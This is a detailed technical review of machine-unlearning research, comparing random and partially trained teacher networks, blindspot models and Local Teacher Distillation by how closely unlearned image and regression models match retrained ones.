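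Chundawat and colleagues also tested partially trained teachers on sub-classes where a random teacher's accuracy left little room for improvement. Retraining reduces accuracy on rockets and mushrooms to 3% or 4%, and a random teacher already comes within three points of that. Babies and sea would have been a better test, because the retrained model still classifies more than 80% of them correctly and, judging by ZRF scores, the random teacher's students overshoot most on them. Chundawat and colleagues did not try a partially trained teacher on either. They also give no ZRF scores or membership-attack results for any student of such a teacher, so it is unclear whether brief training corrects the overshoot.

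Each test used only one amount of teacher training. Comparing the one-epoch teacher with the two-epoch teacher would not show how much training is enough, because the tests also differ in dataset, type of forget set and unlearning rate (0.0001 for sub-classes and 0.001 for whole classes). That would require varying the length of training while holding everything else fixed. The paper leaves the question open: "The right amount of partial training should be decided."

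The paper also does not make clear whether the sub-class teacher began from pretrained weights. If it had the same pretrained start as the original model, 97 updates could have made it a fairly good classifier of the 20 groups. If it began from random weights, they would have made it a much weaker one. These two teachers would give quite different targets for an image of a rocket, but "one epoch on 50% of the retain set" describes both. In the whole-class experiments, the paper labels its CIFAR-100 networks as pretrained but not its CIFAR-10 networks, so the CIFAR-10 teachers probably began from random weights.

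Chundawat and colleagues seem to prefer the random teacher, which they describe as more efficient and generally good enough. They also list not having to train an extra model as an advantage of their method, but a partially trained teacher does have to be trained, which makes the method somewhat slower.

### The blindspot model

In *Deep Regression Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2022), the same four researchers built another method around a partially trained teacher, this time for models that predict a number, such as a person's age, instead of a class. They call the teacher a blindspot model because its training leaves out the forget set. It starts from random weights and trains briefly on the retain set. For the age models, the teacher trained for 2 epochs, compared with 100 for the original model. For a model that rates the similarity of sentences, it trained for 10 epochs,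 compared with 100, and for a model that forecasts electricity use, it trained for 1 epoch, compared with 10.

With u marking forgotten examples as before, the loss is

L = (1 − u) · E(student, true value) + u · [E(student, blindspot) + λ Σⱼ ‖aⱼ(student) − aⱼ(blindspot)‖],

where E is an ordinary regression error such as the absolute difference, aⱼ is the activation (internal output) of a layer, and the sum runs over the last few layers. The researchers set λ to 50. There are two changes from the classification method. On retained examples, the student learns from the true values and has no competent teacher. On forgotten examples, it copies the blindspot model's internal activations as well as its predictions.

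A model that predicts a single number gives no probabilities to compare, so the paper uses Wasserstein distance instead of JS divergence. This is the average amount one model's predictions would have to shift to match the distribution of the other's, measured in years when the model predicts ages. It compares the predictions for the forget set as a whole, so swapping two people's predicted ages doesn't change it. Unlike the classification paper, this one reports how far the original model was from the retrained model. It also proposes a second method, Gaussian Amnesiac, which has no teacher and gives forgotten examples random labels from a bell curve fitted to the real labels.

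| Ages removed, by dataset and network | Original to retrained | Gaussian Amnesiac to retrained | Blindspot student to retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30, AgeDB, ResNet18 | 11.39 | 3.74 | 1.90 |
| 60–100, AgeDB, ResNet18 | 17.74 | 2.71 | 3.66 |
| 0–30, IMDB-Wiki, ResNet18 | 9.26 | 1.62 | 3.84 |
| 60–100, IMDB-Wiki, ResNet18 | 10.68 | 4.03 | 5.05 |
| 60–100, AgeDB, MobileNetV3 | 5.04 | 3.63 | 16.44 |

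In the four ResNet18 tests, the blindspot student was much closer to the retrained model than the original was, but the random-label method came closer still in three of them. Across all nine of the paper's main tests, including those on sentences and electricity, the blindspot student was closer in four and Gaussian Amnesiac in five. When the sentence model had to forget 1,000 random examples, the original model and the blindspot student were both 0.09 from the retrained model, so unlearning brought no gain by this measure.

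The MobileNetV3 result comes from the conference version, in which Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2023) added more networks. On MobileNetV3, the student ended up more than three times as far from the retrained model as the original model was. They nevertheless describe the blindspot method as consistently better than Gaussian Amnesiac on that network.

The conference version also tests the method on the CIFAR-10 class-removal task, and reports the same accuracies for the original and retrained ResNet18 as the earlier paper. Forget accuracy was 10.5%, whereas Chundawat and colleagues got 0% with their partially trained teacher. Tarun and colleagues acknowledge that their figure should be closer to zero. They do not say how long they trained the teacher for this test, and the two methods also use different losses, so the cause of the gap is unclear. But briefly training a teacher on the retained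 classes evidently does not guarantee that the student stops predicting the forgotten class.

### Varying the blindspot model's training

In the conference version, Tarun and colleagues varied how long they trained the blindspot model, which the classification paper did not do. They trained it for between 1 and 50 epochs on AgeDB with ages 0–30 removed, then ran one epoch of unlearning each time.

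| Teacher epochs | Wasserstein distance to retrained | Error on forget set | Membership-attack probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 18.5 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 18.3 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 14.4 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 3.70 | 18.6 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 14.9 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 2.08 | 16.8 | 0.24 |
| *Original model* | 11.39 | 8.1 | 0.72 |
| *Retrained model* | – | 15.1 | 0.07 |

Every setting cut the original model's distance from the retrained model by at least two-thirds, but the distance showed no steady trend as teacher training increased. The paper describes a decline up to five epochs and no significant difference afterwards, yet the 10-epoch teacher's student was as far from the retrained model as the 1-epoch teacher's. Distance and membership-attack probability also gave conflicting results, since five epochs produced the second-smallest distance but an attack probability of 0.65, nearly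 as high as the original model's.

Much of this could be noise, since the sweep appears to use single runs. When the researchers varied λ, a single run with λ = 10 gave a distance of 2.89, while three runs with the same λ averaged 1.59, so differences of about a year between rows of the sweep may not be meaningful. The researchers also argue that the information left about the forget set is at most kc/n after n epochs of teacher training, with k and c constant. They infer the 1/n decline from a plot of the teacher's distance to the retrained model rather than deriving it, and the students' distances do not show this decline.

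Tarun and colleagues also varied how long the student copied the teacher, and this showed a clearer pattern. With a 2-epoch teacher, the student's distance from the retrained model rose from 1.90 after one epoch of unlearning to 5.38 after two and 7.18 after 50. With a 5-epoch teacher, it stayed between 1.1 and 1.2 for one, two and five epochs of unlearning. The distance probably rose with the 2-epoch teacher because the student moved past the retrained model as it copied the teacher's predictions. The student's error on the forget set started at the original model's 8.1 and reached 18.3 after one epoch and about 22 after 50, while the retrained model's error was 15.1. The good result from the 2-epoch teacher therefore depended on stopping early, since the teacher itself was still far from the retrained model. In classification, too, a student's final distance from retraining may depend on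 how far it copies the teacher as well as on how good the teacher's targets are.

The amount of retained data also seemed to matter. The distance was 9.25 with none of the retain set, 6.14 with 10%, 5.82 with 50% and 1.90 with all of it. It is unclear from the paper whether the smaller shares applied only to the teacher's training or also to the unlearning step, so the drop in distance between 50% and 100% may not come from a better teacher.

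No one seems to have repeated the rocket and mushroom comparison. The closest later design is the "unlearning proxy" in *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023), a network with the original model's architecture, trained on the retain set for an adjustable number of epochs. According to that paper, training the proxy for more epochs makes the unlearned model more similar to the retrained one. Dolgova and Stich use a much smaller network and train it only on the retained examples most similar to the forget set.

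## How brief training changes what the teacher says about forgotten data

Brief teacher training halved the student's JS divergence from the retrained model when the forgotten class was rockets, but doubled it when the class was mushrooms. This may be because training changes which classes the teacher rates as likely for images it has never seen. A random teacher gives every class almost the same probability, whereas a retrained model gives more probability to the classes whose retained images resemble the unfamiliar one.

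### Chance-level targets and retrained predictions

In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) removed all the cars from CIFAR-10 and retrained a ResNet18. The new model labelled most cars as trucks. The internal representations of cars and trucks formed separate clusters in the original network but merged in the retrained one.

The researchers measured this by training a simple classifier to tell trucks from other retained test images, using only the network's raw score for "truck". With scores from the retrained model, it classified 90% of the forgotten cars as trucks, compared with 35% for a model that had unlearned cars by training on random labels. When the forgotten class was beavers in CIFAR-100, and the nearest class was shrews, the figures were 75% and 11%. The comparison did not include the two-teacher method, but random labels average out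 to the same even target that a random teacher gives.

The argument for an even target is that a model with no information about an image should do no better than chance at classifying it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Machine Unlearning Methodology base on Stochastic Teacher Network*, and they treat accuracy above or below chance as a sign that the model retains information about the forgotten data. When they removed cats from CIFAR-10, their unlearned model classified 11.4% of cats correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while their retrained model scored 0%. By their criterion, the retrained model would still have information about cats, although it never trained on any. They attribute the 0% to the model's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in certain ways, but if retraining is the standard, an unlearned model has to reproduce that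 tendency.

### An example with three classes

Suppose a model that sorts images into three classes has to forget a photograph of a Boeing. A model retrained on other aircraft gives the photograph a probability of 0.7 for "aeroplane", 0.2 for "bird" and 0.1 for "ship". The table compares these invented predictions with some others.

| Prediction for the Boeing | Aeroplane | Bird | Ship | JS to retrained model (nats) |
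|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.086 |
| Random teacher | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.075 |
| Partially trained teacher, roughly right | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| Partially trained teacher, slightly wrong | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.090 |
| Partially trained teacher, confidently wrong | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.253 |

For the last row, the average of the two distributions is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and each distribution's KL divergence from that average is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.253.

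The roughly right teacher is about a tenth as far from the retrained model as the random teacher is, while the confidently wrong teacher is more than three times as far. Some training can therefore leave a teacher further from the retrained model than no training would. A teacher might become confidently wrong if it had learned that blue backgrounds often mean ships but had not yet learned to recognise wings.

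Training could not do this harm if it simply mixed the retrained model's prediction into the uniform one. The JS divergence between those two predictions is 0.075. Because JS divergence is convex, a target that was a fraction t of the way from uniform to the retrained prediction would be at most (1 − t) · 0.075 from the retrained prediction, and more training would always bring it closer. Training therefore does harm only if the teacher makes mistaken predictions along the way.

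A uniform target also limits how large the error can be. With three classes, it is never more than 0.32 nats from the retrained prediction, while a confident teacher can be up to 0.69 nats away. With 20 classes, the uniform target can be up to 0.59 nats away, so it limits the error much less.

The student rarely copies its target completely, which complicates the comparison. If it moved in a straight line from the original model's prediction to the uniform one, it would pass through (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) a little under halfway. That prediction is only 0.004 nats from the retrained model's, closer than the roughly right teacher's target. The uniform prediction itself is 0.075 nats away, hardly closer than the original model's at 0.086. A random teacher can therefore work well if unlearning stops at the right moment, but nobody can identify that moment without a retrained model.

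Stopping early helps only if the retrained model still ranks the same class highest as the original does. Suppose the retrained model gave the Boeing probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The closest point on the student's path would then be the uniform prediction at its end, still 0.075 away. To get closer, the student would need a teacher that favours "ship".

Rockets and mushrooms belong to this second kind of case, because the retrained model assigns nearly all of them to other classes. The divergences may have moved in opposite directions because the one-epoch teacher favoured the same wrong classes as the retrained model for rockets but different ones for mushrooms. Chundawat and colleagues do not report the teacher's predictions for either sub-class, so this is only a possible explanation, and the difference could also be due to chance. Comparing the teacher's predictions with the retrained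 model's, before any unlearning, would test the explanation directly.

### The theory of target mismatch

Dolgova and Stich show mathematically how a wrong target for forgotten examples affects other examples. They analyse a simple two-class classifier that gives an example with features x the score z = θ · x, where θ is the list of weights. The probability of the first class is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a score (or logit) of zero means a probability of 50%. The model has at least as many weights as training examples, and the original and retrained models give identical scores to every retained example.

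In random-label unlearning, each step draws a new label of 0 or 1 for every forgotten example. The slope of the loss with respect to the score z is σ(z) minus the label. The label averages ½, so the average slope is σ(z) − ½, which pushes positive scores down and negative scores up until they reach zero. A teacher that always outputs 50% gives exactly this slope without the randomness. Dolgova and Stich discuss only random labels, but their analysis should also apply to random teachers that give both labels equal probability.

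Each update changes the weights along the features of the forgotten examples. This also shifts the score of any retained example that shares some of those features. Their Proposition 3.2 gives the size of the shift after T steps for a retained example q:

z_T(q) − z_retrained(q) = (Γ − 1) · z₀(q) + α · (z_T(F) − Γ · z₀(F)).

z₀ and z_T are the scores before and after unlearning, and F stands for the forgotten examples. Γ is the factor by which weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights during training, has reduced the weights, and it equals 1 without weight decay. The coefficients α measure how much of q's features the forgotten examples can reproduce. For a single forgotten example f, α is (x_q · x_f)/(x_f · x_f).

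Suppose there is no weight decay and random labels lower the forgotten example's score from 4 to 1. The score of a retained example with α = 0.5 then falls by half as much, 1.5. If that score was 3, the example's probability falls from 95% to 82%. With α = 0.1, the same score falls by only 0.3 and the probability falls to 94%. This damage, which Dolgova and Stich call localized collateral forgetting, is greatest near the forget set.

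If random-label training with weight decay continues indefinitely, every score tends to zero on average, even for retained examples unlike anything in the forget set. The random labels hold the forgotten examples' scores at zero, and weight decay erases everything else the model learned because no training signal maintains it. The model therefore approaches one that has learned nothing, rather than the retrained model.

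Zhang and colleagues' results for individual classes fit this pattern, although they did not analyse them in this way. Their method first trains the model to copy a random network on the forgotten cats alone, then repairs it with retained data. The first stage lowered accuracy on dogs from 69% to 46% and raised accuracy on cars from 85% to 92%. Retraining without cats instead raised accuracy on dogs to 84%, presumably because the model could no longer mistake them for cats. The repair stage raised accuracy on dogs to 78%. These figures come from a very small network and apparently from single runs.

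### Why training on retained data is not enough

To limit this damage, most practical methods also train on retained data while unlearning. In Proposition 3.3, Dolgova and Stich add the whole retain set with its true labels and let the weight decay approach zero. After full convergence, the model agrees on average with the retrained model on every retained training example.

New examples are different. Suppose that the features of a new example are a combination of retained and forgotten examples, x = x_R + x_F, where x_R is the part built from retained examples and x_F the part built from forgotten ones. The unlearned model's score is then

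z(x) = θ_retrained · x − θ_retrained · x_F.

The second term removes exactly what the retrained model has learned about x_F from other data. Training on retained examples determines the scores of those examples but leaves the rest to the random labels.

The same derivation applies if the teacher gives a forgotten example a score of s instead of zero. If the retrained model would give it r, a new example that contains the forgotten one with weight v has an error of v · (s − r). With v = 0.5 and r = 2, a random teacher (s = 0) makes the new example's score 1 too low. A partially trained teacher with s = 1.5 makes it only 0.25 too low, but one that is confidently wrong, with s = −3, makes it 2.5 too low. The choice of teacher affects predictions for other people's images as well as for the forgotten ones.

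Unlike this model, a deep network changes its internal features during unlearning, and the two-teacher method makes only a single pass over part of the retain set, which is far from convergence. Dolgova and Stich therefore also tested a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 after removing half of the couch images. With random labels, accuracy on the retained couches was 11 points below the retrained model's, compared with 5 points on the retain set as a whole. The damage was concentrated near the forgotten data, as the theory predicts, but the theory also predicts no gap on retained training images at convergence. On unseen couches, random labelling matched the retrained model's average accuracy to within a point. Across the methods they compared, however, deviations from the retrained model were larger for images more similar to the forget set, including test images.

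The same study includes a clear example of a trained teacher that produced poor targets. A small network trained on randomly chosen retained images classified only 0.3% of the forgotten couches correctly, compared with 47% for the retrained model. The random sample presumably contained very few couches. The student trained with that teacher reached 20%, which is 27 points below the retrained model, whereas random labelling had left accuracy 26 points above it.

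### How far random teachers overshoot

Membership inference shows overshoot more directly than accuracy does because it takes confidence into account. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) tested the two-teacher method, commonly called Bad Teacher, on random forget sets of three sizes. Their attack score is the probability a model gives to an image's true label, divided by the average probability from four models trained without the forget set. They summarise the attack by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten image scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one.

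An AUC of 50% means that the attacker cannot tell the two groups apart. An AUC above 50% means that the model is still unusually confident about the forgotten images, and one below 50% means that it is unusually unsure about them. An attacker who knows that the model is unsure about them can reverse the test, which turns an AUC of 25% into 75%.

| Network and share of data forgotten | AUC: original / retrained / Bad Teacher | Forget accuracy: retrained / Bad Teacher |
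|---|---|---|
| Swin-T on Tiny-ImageNet, 1% | 88% / 50% / 25% | 61% / 64% |
| Swin-T on Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 86% / 50% / 28% | 60% / 61% |
| Swin-T on Tiny-ImageNet, 50% | 80% / 50% / 38% | 48% / 61% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 1% | 60% / 50% / 50% | 94% / 100% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 10% | 60% / 50% / 52% | 94% / 99% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 50% | 56% / 50% / 49% | 91% / 95% |

Swin-T is an image transformer, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. With 1% of the data forgotten, the student's accuracy on the forget set was within about two points of the retrained model's, but its AUC was 25 points too low. The original model's AUC was 38 points too high, so unlearning shrank the gap by only about a third and reversed its direction. A student that partly copied an even target would produce this result, because the correct class would often still rank first but with too little probability.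 A simpler attack based on the model's loss gave similar results, with AUCs of 27%, 32% and 41%. All figures are averages over three seeds, and the spread for Bad Teacher's main AUCs on Swin-T was less than one point.

On CIFAR-10, the method's AUC stayed within two points of the retrained model's. The original model's AUC was at most 60%, so there was less to correct. The retrained model also classified more than 90% of the forgotten images correctly, so its top class usually matched the original model's. As in the three-class example, a student can then come close to retraining by becoming slightly less confident and changing no further. The method's forget accuracy was still about four to five points above the retrained model's, so an AUC near 50% did not mean that their predictions matched.

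Mirlach and colleagues did not test a partially trained teacher. Such a teacher could reduce the overshoot on Tiny-ImageNet if it gave the correct class more probability than the others. To do that, it would have to learn to recognise some of the 200 classes in its brief training.

### What networks learn first

Research on ordinary knowledge distillation gives some idea of what a teacher has learned early in training. Neural networks tend to learn the broad, smooth parts of a function before its fine detail, which *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (2020) treats as well known. In a one-dimensional example from that paper, the teacher's scores grew and their shape became more detailed as training went on.

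If image classifiers follow the same pattern, a one-epoch teacher should make only coarse distinctions and have fairly low confidence. It would often group a Boeing with other vehicles instead of animals, but it could also group it with ships because of a blue background. Low confidence would limit the harm from such a mistake, since the slightly wrong teacher in the three-class example was only 0.015 nats further from retraining than the random one. A teacher would do serious harm only if its confidence had grown faster than its ability to tell similar classes apart.

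Targets that look almost even can still contain useful information. Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, flattened teachers' outputs until the top class was less than 0.01 above all the others. They compared these targets with versions that made the lower classes equal or shuffled their order. They concluded that the tiny original differences still taught the student how the classes were related.

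This suggests that a briefly trained teacher may give more guidance than its nearly flat outputs seem to offer. However, Frank and Davis used fully trained teachers, flattened the student's outputs in the same way during training, and trained their students for hundreds of epochs on CIFAR-100. An unlearning student that makes one pass over the forget set has much less opportunity to learn such small differences.

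### Distilling from early checkpoints

Several studies have found that a teacher stopped early can train a student as well as a fully trained teacher can, or better. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) recommends stopping large teachers early, on the grounds that a large network trained for only a few epochs behaves like a smaller one. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation from Model Checkpoints* (2022), two teachers stopped halfway through training were 13.5 and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than their fully trained versions, but their students were between 0.01 and 0.96 points more accurate than students of the fully trained versions.

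A teacher stopped halfway through a long training run has still trained for far more than one epoch. In *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019), the best of five CIFAR-100 teachers trained for 80 of a possible 200 epochs, and the shortest run was 40. *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019) trained teachers for 5, 10, 15 and 100 epochs on the same dataset. In that study, the more accurate teachers produced better students, which suggests that the benefit of stopping early disappears when training is very short.

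The best stopping point also depends on how the student will be used. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) studied classifiers that must resist images altered to fool them. Stopping the teacher's training at an intermediate point produced the most robust student but reduced the student's accuracy on unaltered images. The paper suggests that early-stopped teachers help partly because their predictions are less confident and so contain more information about how classes relate.

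None of these studies tested unlearning, and their results apply to it only in part. They used teachers that had trained on every class they taught, and they trained students for high accuracy or robustness. An unlearning teacher has to predict labels for examples it was never trained on, and the aim is to match a retrained model's predictions, including its mistakes. A teacher that helps students become accurate could therefore be poor for unlearning if its mistakes differ from the retrained model's.

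Starting from pretrained weights would also change the comparison, because a pretrained teacher already has detailed visual features. It mainly needs to learn how they correspond to the new classes, so it may pass through the coarse stage quickly or skip it.

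## How long to train the teacher and on which retained data

Dolgova and Stich have published the most direct test of how much training an unlearning teacher needs. Their method, Local Teacher Distillation, trains a small teacher network on the retained images that most resemble the forget set, then uses the teacher's predictions on the forget set as targets for the student. They varied the teacher's training, size and data, and compared the resulting students with retrained models.

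### How Local Teacher Distillation works

The main experiment used the ResNet-56 from the couch test, with 250 of CIFAR-100's 500 couch images deleted. The method has five steps.

1. Run every training image through the original model and record the output of its second-to-last layer. This list of numbers, called an embedding, is similar for images that the model treats as alike.
2. Average the embeddings of the forgotten images, and score each retained image by its cosine similarity to that average (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Select the k retained images with the highest scores. In this experiment k was 1,000, or 2% of the retain set.
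3. Train a ResNet-8, a much smaller network, on the selected images and their true labels until it classifies 99% of them correctly. This network is the teacher.
4. Record the teacher's class probabilities for each forgotten image, keep the three largest, and rescale them so that they add up to one.
5. Starting from a copy of the original model, train the student on the true labels for the retain set and on the teacher's probabilities for the forget set. This took 20 epochs.

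The student's loss is

L = Σ_retain CE(true label, student) + β · Σ_forget CE(teacher, student),

where β sets the weight of the forgotten images (2 in this experiment) and CE(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ is the cross-entropy. For a fixed target, cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by a constant, so they produce the same updates. The procedure departs from the two-teacher method in other ways, though. True labels take the place of the competent teacher, and the student trains on the whole retain set 20 times, whereas Chundawat and colleagues' students trained on 30% of it once.

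Keeping only three of the teacher's probabilities speeds up convergence, but it changes the target, even though those three hold more than 90% of the total. If they hold exactly 90%, the shortened prediction has a JS divergence of 0.036 nats from the full one, which matters if the differences between students are only a few hundredths.

The argument for choosing similar images comes from a linear model in which the teacher trains on a single retained example. This teacher can predict only the part of a forgotten example's feature vector that points in the same direction as its training example. If the cosine similarity between the two examples is c, the missing part has √(1 − c²) times the length of the full vector, and the upper bound on the student's error is proportional to the missing part's length. That length is 95% of the full length at a similarity of 0.3, 66% at 0.75 and 44% at 0.9.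 A real teacher trains on many images and can combine their features, so these percentages motivate choosing similar images but do not predict the teacher's accuracy.

### Results with part of a class deleted

Dolgova and Stich compared the method with six others, including random labels and influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would differ without the forgotten data. The average gap in the table is the mean absolute difference from the retrained model on four measures: forget accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and the share of forgotten images that a membership attack classifies as non-members. All figures are averages over five runs.

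| Model | Forgotten couches | Retained couches | Unseen couches | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% | – |
| Random labels | 73.2% | 88.2% | 50.2% | 12.2 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% | 6.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 2.4 |

Local Teacher Distillation had the smallest average gap of the seven methods. Its forget accuracy was 6 points above the retained model's, which is less than the standard deviation of 8.4 points across its runs. Influence unlearning had the second-smallest average gap despite losing 25 points on the retained couches. Couches make up 0.5% of the retain set, so misclassifying all of them would lower retain accuracy by only half a point.

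The experiment did not include the two-teacher method, so random labels are the nearest substitute for a random teacher. Dolgova and Stich repeated the test on five randomly chosen classes to check that couches were not a special case. Each group of three figures below gives the accuracy of the retrained model, random labels and Local Teacher Distillation, in that order.

| Class with half its images deleted | Forgotten images | Unseen images of the class |
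|---|---|---|
| Couch | 47% / 73% / 53% | 50% / 50% / 43% |
| Oak tree | 61% / 72% / 54% | 57% / 48% / 44% |
| Apple | 79% / 88% / 74% | 82% / 78% / 74% |
| Hamster | 73% / 81% / 79% | 73% / 64% / 67% |
| Road | 86% / 91% / 81% | 88% / 83% / 83% |
| Shark | 55% / 71% / 50% | 43% / 39% / 31% |

The method again had the smallest average gap for every class, but its advantage on forgotten images was smaller than for couches. Over the five extra classes, forget accuracy differed from the retrained model's by an average of 5.8 points with the local teacher and 9.8 points with random labels, although random labels came slightly closer for roads.

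On unseen images of the affected class, the local teacher's student was less accurate than the retrained model in all six cases. Using random labels gave accuracy closer to the retrained model's in four of them. These results fit poorly with the target-mismatch theory, which predicts that better targets for the forget set should also improve predictions for similar new images.

The local teacher compares better on the difference between the two columns. A retrained model has never trained on the forgotten couches, so it classifies them about as well as unseen couches (47% and 50%). The random-label student was 23 points more accurate on forgotten couches than on unseen ones, a sign of remaining memorisation, while the local teacher's student was 10 points more accurate. In all six classes, the local teacher brought this difference closer to the retrained model's. Its students seem to have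 lost more of what they had memorised about particular images, along with some general ability to recognise the class.

Deleting 90% of the couches, which leaves only 50 in the retain set, was harder. The retrained model classified 17% of the forgotten couches correctly, compared with 11% for the local teacher's student and 46% for the random-label student. Local Teacher Distillation had an average gap of 2.7 points, slightly smaller than influence unlearning's 2.9. But its accuracy on the 50 retained couches was 76%, while the retrained model's was 99%.

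Dolgova and Stich also tested a small vision transformer on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. With half of the 9s deleted, the retrained model classified 75% of the forgotten digits correctly and the local teacher's student 84%, but the method still had the smallest average gap, at 2.6 points. With 90% deleted, its average gap rose to 9.8 points, compared with 3.4 for AMUN, a method that uses adversarial examples. Most of the student's gap came from the membership attack, which classified 88% of the forgotten images as non-members for the student but only 56% for the retrained model. The student had become less sure of those images than a model that never trained on them, which is the same kind of overshoot that random teachers cause.

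### Errors near the forget set

Dolgova and Stich also found damage concentrated near the forget set. When they deleted the 9s from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits whose embeddings were closest to the 9s lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. They derived the pattern exactly for gradient ascent, which removes an example by reversing its training signal. In linear regression, the extra error on a retained example grows with the square of its overlap with the deleted one, so half the overlap means a quarter of the extra error.

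For CIFAR-100, images were sorted into bins by similarity to the forget set, and the student was compared with the retrained model in each bin on accuracy and on the average probability given to the correct class. With half of the couch images deleted, most methods deviated sharply in the bins nearest the forget set, but the local teacher's student stayed close to the retrained model in every bin. On SVHN with 90% deletion, the local teacher's student also deviated near the forget set, especially in its confidence on the most similar test images, though less than many other methods did. These differences are signed averages, so a probability 0.3 above the retrained model's on one image cancels a probability 0.3 below it on another image in the same bin.

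The pattern also appears when the forget set is not a single class. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, deleted a random 5,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For each deleted image, they found the most similar retained image of the same class and measured accuracy on these neighbours separately. Their method mainly resets neurons that matter more to the forgotten data than to the retained data. It consistently reduced the damage to neighbours across eleven settings.

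Research on language models has found similar results. *PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that unlearning had less effect on data farther from the forget set in every setting tested. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should LLMs Forget* that answers to retained questions changed most for questions close to the forget set. When they sampled nearby retained examples more often during unlearning, their retention score rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. However, they measured change from the original model, and retraining would have changed some of those answers too.

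### Which retained images the teacher needs

To test whether similarity matters, Dolgova and Stich compared the teacher trained on random images, which recognised almost no couches, with teachers trained on the nearest and the least similar retained images.

| Teacher's training images | Teacher: forgotten couches | Student: forgotten couches | Student: retained couches | Student: unseen couches |
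|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 47.9% | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% |
| Random | 0.3% | 20.0% | 97.6% | 37.6% |
| Least similar | 0.0% | 15.9% | 96.2% | 37.8% |
| *Retrained model, for comparison* | – | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% |

A random sample of 1,000 retained images would contain about five couches. The nearest 1,000 probably include most of the 250 retained couches, along with images of similar furniture.

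The failure of random data does not carry over to the teachers that Chundawat and colleagues trained, because they used a random half of the retain set. If mushrooms were the class to forget, that half would include about 1,000 images from the other four categories in the same group. Selecting neighbours lets a teacher learn the relevant distinctions from far fewer images, but a large enough random sample also contains those neighbours.

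In the table, the student's accuracy on retained couches was between 96% and 98% whatever the teacher's data, even when the teacher almost never recognised a couch. With random labels it was 88%. Better targets therefore can't be the main reason why Local Teacher Distillation protects retained couches so well. Its final stage used a different optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight updates) and lower learning rates. That optimiser did not improve the five other methods on which Dolgova and Stich tried it, but their full training procedure still differed from that of Local Teacher Distillation. The teacher's data had a clear effect on forgotten couches and perhaps a small one on unseen couches, where the 5-point difference is within the variation between runs.

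### Choosing the number of neighbours

The number of neighbours, k, affects the teacher's predictions. If every selected image is a couch, the teacher learns to label everything a couch and so classifies 100% of the forgotten couches correctly. As k grows, other classes enter the sample and the teacher's forget accuracy falls. The close match between the teacher (47.9%) and the retrained model (47.4%) therefore depends on choosing a suitable k. The obvious way to choose it would be to compare teachers with a retrained model, which is not available in practice.

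Dolgova and Stich propose three signals that need no retrained model. They trained teachers on 100 to 2,700 neighbours and looked for a range where the results were stable.

- They counted how many forgotten images each teacher assigned to each class, and calculated the KL divergence between the counts for successive values of k. The changes were small at first and then became large, which they interpret as the point where less relevant images start to add noise.
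- They tracked the teacher's accuracy on the forget set. It fell, levelled off, and fell again at about the point where the class counts became unstable.
- They took one step of gradient ascent on the forgotten images, using a copy of the original model, and measured the loss of accuracy at each level of similarity. The retained images that suffered most mark the neighbourhood that the teacher should cover.

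The stable range corresponded to a minimum similarity of about 0.72 to 0.76, and a threshold of 0.75 gave roughly 1,000 images. Similar thresholds worked for the other five CIFAR-100 classes. On SVHN, the researchers used 4,500 images when half of the 9s were deleted and 1,200 when 90% were deleted, so a fixed number of images would not suit every case.

They then checked the choice against a retrained model. The KL divergence between the teacher's and the retrained model's class counts dropped sharply as k increased from its smallest values, then changed little. But class counts are a weak test of whether two models make the same predictions. Suppose one model calls the first 125 forgotten images couches and the other 125 beds, and a second model does the reverse. Their class counts are identical, so the KL divergence is zero, yet they disagree on every image. If both are certain of their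 answers, the average JS divergence between their predictions is the maximum, 0.693 nats. Dolgova and Stich do not report a JS divergence for individual images, for either the teacher or the student.

A trained teacher adds information beyond the labels of nearby images. A student trained without a teacher, on targets built directly from the labels of 1,000 nearby images, classified 67% of the forgotten couches correctly, 20 points more than the retrained model. With 500 nearby images, it classified 83% correctly. Label counts reflect how common couches are in the neighbourhood, whereas a teacher's predictions can reflect whether a particular couch looks more like a bed or a chair.

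Choosing nearby data also matters for small assistant models in language-model unlearning. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) train two such assistants and use them to correct the main model's raw scores as it writes an answer. One assistant learns from 40 retained examples close to the forget set, so that the correction does not remove knowledge the model should keep. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting and retention, the method scored 0.59 with the nearest examples, 0.34 with random ones and 0.33 with the most distant.

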